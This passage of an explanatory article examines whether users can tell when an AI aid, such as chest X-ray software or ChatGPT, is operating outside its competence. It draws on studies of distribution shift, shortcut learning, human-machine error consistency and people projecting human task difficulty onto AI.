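# Whether people can recognize when an AI aid is operating outside its competence

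## What it means for a case to lie outside an AI aid's competence

An AI aid is a system that gives a person advice, a prediction or an answer and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a language model that answers a nurse's question about a drug dose. An aid can be right most of the time and still fail often on particular kinds of case. A case lies outside an aid's competence if the aid errs too often on cases of that kind for its advice to be worth following. Users need some way to recognize these cases, because the advice usually comes in the same form as it does for other cases.

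An infant's chest X-ray can lie outside the competence of a program developed only for adults. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran one such commercial program on 2,273 chest films of patients aged 18 or younger at a South Korean hospital. The program scores each film for abnormality and marks the suspicious area if the score passes 15%. On a four-month-old girl's normal film, it marked a nodule and a patch of diseased lung, with a score of 88%. The marked area was her thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in infants and shrinks with age. The film of a 17-month-old boy who did have pneumonia scored 91%. A doctor could not have told from the scores alone which alarm was false.

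### How new cases differ from the training data

A model's training distribution is the range and mix of cases it learned from. A case unlike those is called out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar for short, and a case like them is called in-distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is now given.

A model uses an input x, such as a film or a patient's record, to predict an outcome y. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution of x and y, and classifies shifts by what has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes. In prior probability shift, outcomes become more or less common, which changes p(y). In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x), changes, so the same input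 now points to a different outcome.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a model that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule linking picture to label holds, but the model's training included no drawings. A more severe case is an input from a class the model has no label for, such as an airplane given to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog", where either answer is wrong.

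Heart size in the X-ray study is an example of concept shift. Radiologists divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and the normal limit is 50% in adults but 60% in newborns. A ratio of 55% therefore means an enlarged heart in an adult but a normal one in a newborn. Such ratios also appear in adult training data, where they indicate an enlarged heart. The program, which was trained on adults, reported an enlarged heart in a three-month-old boy whose ratio was normal for his age.

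Concept shift can also happen suddenly across a whole hospital. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising spurious alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that around the arrival of COVID-19, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan judged the alerts spurious, but the rise alone does not prove this, because the number of patients fell by 35% over the same weeks and those who remained may have been sicker.

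The two shifts differ in how easily a person can spot them. A doctor can tell from a film that the patient is an infant. But a feverish patient in April 2020 looked much like one in January, so the doctor had to know about the pandemic to recognize the shift.

### Out-of-distribution does not mean wrong

By the manufacturer's own statement of intended use, every film in the Korean study was out-of-distribution. Yet the program did well on most of them. With heart size left out, it was right on 96.9% of the films of children over two, close to the 97–99% that the vendor reports for adults. Children aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of the patients it got wrong. Subtracting one group from the total leaves an accuracy of about 75% for these youngest children. Familiarity and correctness thus vary separately:

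| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution** (adult films) | 97–99% of films, by the vendor's figures | The remaining 1–3% |
| **Out-of-distribution** (children's films) | 96.9% of films over age two; about 75% at two or under, including the boy's pneumonia | About 3% of films over age two; about 25% at two or under, including the girl's thymus |

These figures probably overstate the program's accuracy somewhat. A single radiologist supplied the correct answers while able to see the software's output, and a film counted as correctly positive even if the program found only some of its lesions. Other studies found worse results for adult software. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, and 18 of them reported worse performance on children. The software found 68–100% of lung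 nodules in adults but 26–68% in children. Unfamiliarity is a reason to expect more errors, but how many more depends on the case, and a ten-year-old's chest is evidently similar enough to an adult's for most purposes.

Some familiar cases are ambiguous, and a model may get them wrong however many similar cases it was trained on (the top right cell of the table). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as two related problems. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many later methods confuse the two. They point out that a model's uncertainty about which label to assign does not reveal whether the input differs from its training data. The cat-and-dog classifier, for example, may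 confidently label the airplane a cat. A person who considers only whether a case is familiar to the aid makes a similar mistake, because the aid can also get familiar cases wrong.

### Why nobody outside the company can map a language model's training data

A radiologist can check a program's label to see whether it is for adults, but Laborie and colleagues cite a review of 213 regulated radiology devices, most of which had missing or unclear information about use in children. The user of a language model has far less information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Five of its 100 indicators concern the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could replicate it. The developers averaged 15% on these five indicators, and eight of them,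 including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero.

New laws have so far done little to show users what a model was trained on. California has required a summary of training data since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act requires one too. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for the European summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. In October, Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, still described early compliance as "broad and vague" at best. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, so a pharmacist cannot use it to find out whether the training data covered a particular drug interaction.

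Full disclosure of training data would be of limited help, because a language model does not have one training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) describes training in stages, each with its own data: first a huge body of text, then examples of instructions with good responses, then usually data on which answers people prefer. An input can be ordinary for one stage and unlike anything in another. For a question about tenancy law in a language with few speakers, the first stage might include plenty of relevant text and the second no example of a good answer. Even researchers find it hard to identify an input that is certainly new to a large model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a way to create one by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing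 errors, and then adding typos.

The user is left to estimate the local error rate, which is how often the aid is wrong on a given kind of task in the setting where the person uses it. This requires collecting answers of that kind and checking them. If a clinic checks 50 answers about drug interactions and finds five wrong, its estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. The checking is laborious, but a published accuracy figure is a poor substitute. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) note in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the test cases resemble the training cases by design. For language models, the test questions themselves may also have been in the training data. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much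 the two overlap.

### Measuring whether people rely on an aid well

Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues sort decisions by whether the advice was correct and whether the person agreed with it. They call agreement with wrong advice overtrust and disagreement with correct advice undertrust.

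Two rates measure how well a person tells bad advice from good. The hit rate is the share of bad-advice cases that the person distrusts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good-advice cases that the person distrusts. Neither rate means much alone, since a person who distrusts everything has a hit rate of 100%. Both rates also depend on whether a study uses "bad advice" to mean single wrong answers or all advice on a kind of case outside the aid's competence.

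Two other measures apply to confidence, whether the aid states it or the user feels it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the aid is right, so nine in ten answers given at 90% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the cases where the aid is right from those where it is wrong, whatever the average level of confidence.

### When distrust pays

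Suppose that 90% of cases are familiar to an aid and 10% are unfamiliar. The aid gets 95% of the familiar cases right and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A person working alone gets 80% of each kind right. If the person always followed the aid, they would get 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5%, of all cases right. If they recognized every unfamiliar case and overrode the aid only on those, they would get 93.5% right, a gain of two percentage points.

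Now let the recognition be imperfect. The person distrusts a share h of the unfamiliar cases (the hit rate) and a share f of the familiar ones (the false-alarm rate). Each unfamiliar case they take over raises the chance of a right answer by 20 points, from 60% to 80%. Each familiar case they take over lowers it by 15, from 95% to 80%. Weighting by how common the cases are gives

accuracy = 0.915 + 0.02h − 0.135f

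Distrusting the aid therefore improves accuracy only if the hit rate, h, is more than 6.75 times the false-alarm rate, f. Someone who catches 60% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly doubts 20% of the familiar ones reaches 90.0% accuracy, which is worse than always following the aid. With the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 5%, they reach 92.0%. Even someone who catches every unfamiliar case has to keep false alarms below about 15% to do better than the aid alone. General wariness lowers accuracy here because it raises h and f together.

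In the same example, an aid's confidence can be calibrated without discriminating between familiar and unfamiliar cases, or the reverse. An aid that reported 91.5% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated over this mix of cases, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to doubt. One that reported 70% on familiar cases and 40% on unfamiliar ones would separate the two kinds perfectly, but a user who took those numbers at face value would always prefer their own judgment, which is right 80% of the time, and would lose 11.5 points of accuracy.

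The arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the time and effort of working out a case oneself. It also assumes that, within each kind of case, the person is equally likely to distrust right and wrong answers, and that after overriding the aid, they do as well as if they had never seen its advice. Finally, it assumes that people are as accurate on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, although their accuracy can fall on unusual cases too. If it were 70% on unfamiliar cases, the break-even ratio would double to 13.5.

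If p is the share of unfamiliar cases, the break-even ratio is (1 − p)/p, multiplied by the loss on a familiar case and divided by the gain on an unfamiliar one. When p is 10%, the ratio is 9 × 0.15/0.20 = 6.75. It drops to 3 when p is 20% and to 1.75 when p is 30%. The ratio also falls if mistakes on unfamiliar cases become more harmful. If they become five times as harmful, it falls from 6.75 to 1.35, but it doesn't change if all mistakes become five times as harmful.

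Whether a case lies outside an aid's competence can also depend on the effort of solving it oneself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give one point for a correct decision and deduct β points for a wrong one and λ points for solving the case oneself. A rational person whose own accuracy is *a* should then accept the advice whenever its chance of being right is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). If *a* is 80% and effort carries no penalty, the threshold is 80%, and the aid's 60% falls short. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the threshold drops to 55%. The person should then follow the aid even on the unfamiliar cases, so by definition they are no longer outside its competence. If β rises to 9, the threshold rises to 75% and those cases are outside its competence again.

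Spotting individual errors could raise accuracy more than spotting unfamiliar cases. The aid in the example is wrong on 8.5% of all cases, and more than half of those errors are on familiar ones. If the person could pick out every wrong answer and were still right on 80% of those cases, accuracy would reach 98.3%. The break-even ratio, now comparing wrong answers with right ones instead of unfamiliar cases with familiar ones, would be about 2.7. The 80% is generous, since questions the aid gets wrong may well be hard for people too.

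## Why a case can look ordinary to a person and unfamiliar to a model

A user's first cue that a case may be unfamiliar to a model is how the input looks. A doctor, for example, can see that a chest X-ray is an infant's. But many unfamiliar cases look ordinary to people, because a model can depend on features that people overlook or have learned to ignore. A strange appearance is also an unreliable warning, since models do well on some inputs that look bizarre to people.

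### How a model comes to depend on features people ignore

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible. The model can learn to rely on any feature that improves the match, even if it is unrelated to what the label means. Relying on a feature that merely happens to accompany the label is called shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) traced many of deep learning's problems to it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

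Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. Many of the pneumothorax X-rays in public datasets show patients who already have a drain. The drain is obvious, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint. A model that learns to find drains will get many training labels right. It will also do well on test X-rays from the same hospital, where treated patients have drains. But it will tend to miss patients without a drain, who most need the diagnosis. A radiologist knows that the drain was put in after the diagnosis and ignores it.

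Researchers usually measure such models by the AUC, the chance that a random film with the disease gets a higher score than a random film without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier pneumothorax model with an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. The paper's own classifier, built on a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical text, scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because some of the labels were wrong. Of the five films the researchers inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

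### Chest X-rays from another hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

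Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films had the label, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without considering the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random film with pneumonia ranks above a random film without it. About 92% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH, so the hospital alone puts 73% of such pairs in the right order. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right, which brings the total to about 0.86.

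A network can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. One that the researchers trained for this purpose correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source.

The pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. It did about as well in Indiana as within either training hospital, but there it could no longer benefit from telling the two hospitals apart. A doctor in Indiana who relied on the AUC of 0.931 would have expected too much of the model, and the films would have looked ordinary.

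To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each. The sets differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
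| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the training hospitals differed from each other, the better the model scored on their films and the worse it tended to score on films from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain by up to about 0.1 either way. The rise at the training hospitals is much more certain.

Even the researchers did not spot every such clue at first. Another of their networks separated films taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only after going through the images by hand that the departments used machines from different makers and that the emergency films had been stored with light and dark reversed.

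Early COVID-19 models had even worse training data. Developers often took all the positive films from one source and all the negative films from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models with 408 positive films from publications and websites and 112,120 negative films from NIH. On films from Spanish hospitals, the models lost half their predictive performance.

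The researchers then edited individual films. They swapped the markers that label left and right between a COVID-positive film and a negative one. The positive film's marker multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 on the negative film by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85). In another film, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. A doctor would give neither change any weight in a diagnosis. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset, whose positive and negative films all came from one region of Spain, but models trained on it also performed badly on films from elsewhere.

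Some models perform about as well on outside data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 in internal testing and 0.79–0.82 on three outside datasets. Data collection may explain part of the difference between studies. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a public COVID-19 dataset in which sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate positive from negative X-rays, and three datasets curated by medical professionals in which they did not. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate on outside data and still rely on shortcuts. For example, if the disease is more common in men, a network can use the patient's sex as a shortcut, because it can detect sex from an X-ray taken at any hospital.

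The problem persists in larger and newer models. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest films and ran four existing models on the results. All four also changed their scores for diseases that had not been added. The least affected, a large model called Ark+, raised its scores for every disease tested by 20 to 58 percentiles when the researchers added a lung mass. Some of these changes may have been correct, since the generator often enlarged the heart as well.

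A model can also fail at a new hospital while still ranking films well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on NIH films and set a cutoff score above which each would report a finding. At Stanford, one of them still ranked films for edema, or fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82. But its scores had shifted relative to the cutoff, and the share of edema cases it reported fell from 42.4% at NIH to 0.8%, or one film in 121. In the missed cases, the doctor would have seen an ordinary film and received no alert.

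In Hanoi, by contrast, the same model's average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were more accurate. A film's origin is a better cue to distribution shift than its appearance, but the doctor can't tell from it whether the aid has become less accurate. Heatmaps, which color the areas that most affected a model's score, helped DeGrave and colleagues discover shortcuts, but at NIH and Stanford the share of a heatmap that fell on the chest hardly separated correct reports from false ones.

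### Strange-looking inputs that a model handles well

Image-recognition models can be more accurate than people on pictures that look strange to people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared the two on 17 sets of altered images. The models were more accurate on 12 of them, including sets of images that were rotated, had false colors or were covered in noise. Someone who overrode a model whenever a picture looked odd would have raised many false alarms and lowered accuracy on those 12 sets.

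People and models also made their mistakes on different images. The usual measure of this is error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of images right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. Error consistency is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

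Error consistency measures how much more often a person and a model are right or wrong on the same images than their accuracies alone would predict. If chance predicts that they will be right or wrong together on 68% of images, and they are on 84%, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that knowing which images the person got wrong doesn't help predict which ones the model got wrong.

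On sketches, models trained on very large image collections were almost as consistent with people as people are with one another. On the 12 sets where models were more accurate than people, a large gap in consistency remained, and the more robust models did not narrow it.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the images from the same human data in a different way. Because people have no known training distribution, the researchers ranked 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how far each lowered human accuracy. Models that learn from images together with text made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's. People were also often more accurate than models when the blur was strong. The gap had therefore not closed by 2026, although the comparison relies on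 older human responses, from only four people per distorted condition.

### Guessing what a machine will call an odd image

Some evidence suggests that people understand machine vision better than this. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures that other researchers had designed to make image classifiers give wrong answers. Many were abstract patterns that a classifier had labeled with high confidence as a familiar object, such as a bagel. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these patterns, each with the classifier's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other patterns, and guessed which the classifier had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 98% of them did better than chance.

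The result held when the task became harder. When the alternative was the machine's second choice, 91% of people still did better than chance, and 88% did when all 48 labels were shown at once. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify and misclassify images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that counting people who beat chance hides how often they were wrong. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser matches the machine on one image on average, so two matches were enough to count as better than chance. By that method, 45% of blindfolded participants would have appeared to agree with the machine. The average person in the 48-label task matched the machine on about five images, or 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and nobody matched it on half of the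 48 images.

The wrong labels offered alongside the machine's label also affected how often people chose it. For a glowing orange curve that the machine called a volcano, Dujmović and colleagues offered lighter, missile and table lamp as alternatives, since all of them can contain a similar shape. Across ten such images, people chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. People seem to have ruled out labels that obviously did not fit, which helps them find the machine's label only when the alternatives are poor.

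Both results can be true, because people often see what in an odd picture might suggest a label but usually can't tell which of several plausible labels the machine will choose. The user of an aid instead has to decide whether to believe an answer the aid has already given. The machine had misclassified every picture in the first experiment, so the experiment could not measure how well people tell wrong answers from right ones.

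### Asking people what a model was trained on

There seem to be no experiments in which users see a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and are asked which ones resemble a model's training data. The closest is a small exercise in an appendix to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). It used two collections of small photographs, one with ten categories of object and one with 100. Testers saw 20 pictures at a time, drawn from both collections, and clicked those that belonged to the ten categories. Their AUC was 0.959.

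The testers had a list of the ten categories, so they only had to recognize what each picture showed. Recognizing the picture's contents would be enough to spot the airplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier, but it would not help with a film from Indiana, which shows the same organs and diseases as the training films. Users of commercial aids also rarely have such a list.

In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), 149 participants predicted a classifier's output for 60 images, in some cases with four similar images alongside, and rated their confidence. Correct predictions don't show that people can judge whether the training data covered an input, because a person can correctly expect a cat-and-dog classifier to call a fox a dog. The hit rate and false-alarm rate of people's judgments about training data therefore remain unknown. Software can score how unfamiliar an input is, but that score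 doesn't measure whether a person could have told.

### Questions that differ only in wording

A language model breaks text into short pieces, so a typing error, an abbreviation or a different word order changes its input. A reader usually passes over such differences, much as a person looking at an X-ray may ignore the side marker.

Language models sometimes answer two wordings of the same question differently. One possible reason is that the model has learned a shortcut, relying on a particular phrase instead of the question's meaning. Suppose most questions in the training text that began "Is it safe to take" were followed by a warning. A model could learn to give a warning whenever a question begins that way. If a nurse asked what happens when a patient takes two drugs together, instead of whether it is safe to take them together, she might get no warning. Both wordings look ordinary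 to her and seem to ask the same thing, so she has no reason to doubt one answer more than the other.

Text can also be familiar to a model but look strange to a person. Computer code with the spaces removed looks like noise to most people, though a model may have been trained on a lot of it.

Unlike a doctor with a single film, the nurse can easily create another version of her case by rewording the question. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree, because a model that has learned something false can repeat it however she asks.

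## Judging where an AI will fail by what people find difficult

Someone who can't tell whether a case is unfamiliar to a model can still judge how hard the task seems. Most people expect a student who solves difficult equations to manage simple sums, and they tend to expect the same of an AI. Human projection is the assumption that tasks are hard or easy for an AI if they are hard or easy for people. If it were true, users could trust an aid on tasks people find easy and doubt it on tasks people find hard.

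### Projection as a model of belief

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, model projection in two parts. First, a person assumes that whoever does a task has a single level of ability in that field, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests use similar models to score pupils. Second, the person judges difficulty by human standards, even when an AI is doing the task.

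Suppose that ability is either high or low. High ability means success on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while low ability means success on 60% and 10%. A failure on an easy task then has a 5% chance under high ability and a 40% chance under low ability, so it favors low ability by 8 to 1. On a hard task the chances of failure are 40% and 90%, so a failure favors low ability by only 2.25 to 1. For someone who starts out thinking that high and low ability are equally likely, a single result changes expectations as follows:

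| Result seen | Evidence favors | Chance of high ability | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Neither | 50% | 35% |
| Failure on an easy task | Low ability, 8 to 1 | 11% | 16% |
| Failure on a hard task | Low ability, 2.25 to 1 | 31% | 25% |
| Success on an easy task | High ability, 1.6 to 1 | 61% | 41% |
| Success on a hard task | High ability, 6 to 1 | 86% | 53% |

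This reasoning is sound for a person whose abilities fit the model, but it can mislead about an AI, because what people find easy may not be easy for the AI. If an AI fails one task in five regardless of how hard people find the task, failing a simple sum is no worse a sign than failing a difficult proof.

Projection can also be partial:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

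The weight λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula for a person who starts from human difficulty and then gets an imprecise hint about what is hard for the AI. The less precise the hint, the larger λ should be. It may therefore be reasonable for a user who knows little about an AI to rely on human difficulty, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not insist that projection is a bias.

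### Predicting ChatGPT's results on school math

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international math test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while the average adult solved 67%. Its failure rate was around 20% on both easy and hard problems, and human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

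Next, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and 222 others estimated the chance that a random participant had. Neither group knew about the other. Everyone tried the problems first and could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. For each one-point increase in the percentage of people who got a problem wrong, estimates fell by about 0.66 points for a human and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Estimates for ChatGPT dropped from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, although its actual success rate hardly changed.

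The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, close to the true 82%, but people were poor at predicting which problems it would solve. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The slope for ChatGPT may be smaller because people thought machines are good at math, which would raise their estimates most on hard problems, rather than because they only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Among people judging other humans, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of 0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

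The experiment also tested how people react to a single result. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised their estimate. The researchers estimated by regression that success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest. Failure on one of the easiest lowered them about 5 points more than failure on one of the hardest. The two-ability example predicts the direction of both differences, but ChatGPT's results did not justify either one.

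### Using an AI for everything or for nothing

Projection can also affect how people divide work with an AI. Suppose someone tries an AI only on hard tasks and finds that it does better than people. If they project fully, they will conclude that it has more ability than people, expect it to do better on easy tasks too, and hand those over. If it does worse than people on the hard tasks, they will stop using it altogether. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, using the AI for just one of two kinds of task is never stable. A choice is stable if it is the best one given the person's beliefs, and those beliefs fit the observed results as well as the person's model allows. Never using the AI is always stable, because someone who never tries it sees no evidence against a low opinion of it.

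In the experiment that tested this, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of each. Participants went through 60 problems, half of each kind. They assigned each problem to a person or to the AI and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The expected scores show how much was at stake:

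| Problems assigned to the AI | Expected number solved out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Hard only | 14.4 |
| Both kinds | 13.2 |
| Neither kind | 10.1 |
| Easy only | 8.9 |

For one group, the AI was called "Morgan", had a humanlike logo, and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other group, it was called a "black box" and described without comparing it to a person. At the end, 34% of the 59 people in the Morgan group assigned the AI both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

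The black box lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could by itself have led them to assign it less work. But the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers accounted for those expectations. The evidence that the black box improved decisions is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced full adoption but did not make the best choice more common. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The gain in good decisions therefore comes from 117 people who saw these labels.

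Even with Morgan, most people in the second sample learned to split the work, which full projection would rule out. Those who used the AI for everything also lost only about 1.2 problems in 20. The worst choice was to use the AI only on easy problems, which is what someone who trusts an AI on easy tasks and doubts it on hard ones would do.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People also judge an AI's mistake by whether a sensible person could have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the parent's and displays its answer. Staff have checked the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake is a good answer to the wrong question. In one of the researchers' examples, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food would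 both be useless, but a person might more easily make the first mistake.

The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which parents had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. In each pair, one answer was a much more understandable mistake than the other. They then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three helpful exchanges followed by two failures, either both understandable or both strange.

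Strange failures reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than understandable ones did, and reduced their trust 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of articles. Of those who had seen strange failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen strange failures (about six people) used it, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15).

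People clearly react to how strange a mistake is, but they may not be wrong to. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake reveals little about Dewey, because its measure of similarity differs from a person's and most of its answers are very useful. However, they compared equally useful answers and did not test whether strange mistakes come with a higher error rate. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food has some reason to suspect that Dewey's matching works badly.

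### Predicting an AI that works differently

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people who had done a task themselves could predict when an AI would fail at it. 119 students each played 30 rounds of a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first half to three quarters of 40 recorded landing attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a person, and predicted whether each would succeed.

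The AI and the person in the recordings succeeded equally often but flew differently. People often steadied the ship above the target and then came down. The AI tended to steer outside the flags first and then slide the ship along the ground into place. Students who knew which of the two was flying made these predictions:

| | AI landings | Human landings |
|---|---|---|
| Failed landings that students expected to fail | 54.2% | 65.9% |
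| Successful landings that students expected to fail | 38.4% | 30.2% |

These are hit rates and false-alarm rates for expecting failure, and the students did worse on both when judging the AI. Overall, they were right about roughly 59% of the AI's landings and 68% of the person's. Both figures are better than chance, as Kandul and colleagues point out, but 60% of the landings succeeded, so a student who always predicted success would have done at least as well on the AI's landings without watching them.

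The students did not notice the gap and thought they had predicted both equally well. A similar gap appeared among students who did not know who was flying, so the label "AI" can't explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the AI's different way of flying. Students who had played better were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. This does not rule out that real expertise helps, because the game was new to most of the students and only 10.5% of their own landings succeeded.

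### Where human difficulty does predict errors

The math problems were an extreme case, since how hard people found them was almost unrelated to ChatGPT's results. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger relationship across 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM series. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled words, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions from basic to graduate level, and edited or reformatted information such as conference schedules.

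The researchers first asked participants, mostly non-experts, to judge how likely people were to fail at tasks such as adding numbers and unscrambling words. They used these judgments to choose a measure of difficulty for most of the tasks, such as the number of letters in a scrambled word, and to convert all the measures to a common scale of expected human failure. On this scale, adding 24,427 and 7,120 was rated at 35%, and unscrambling one seven-letter word at 50%.

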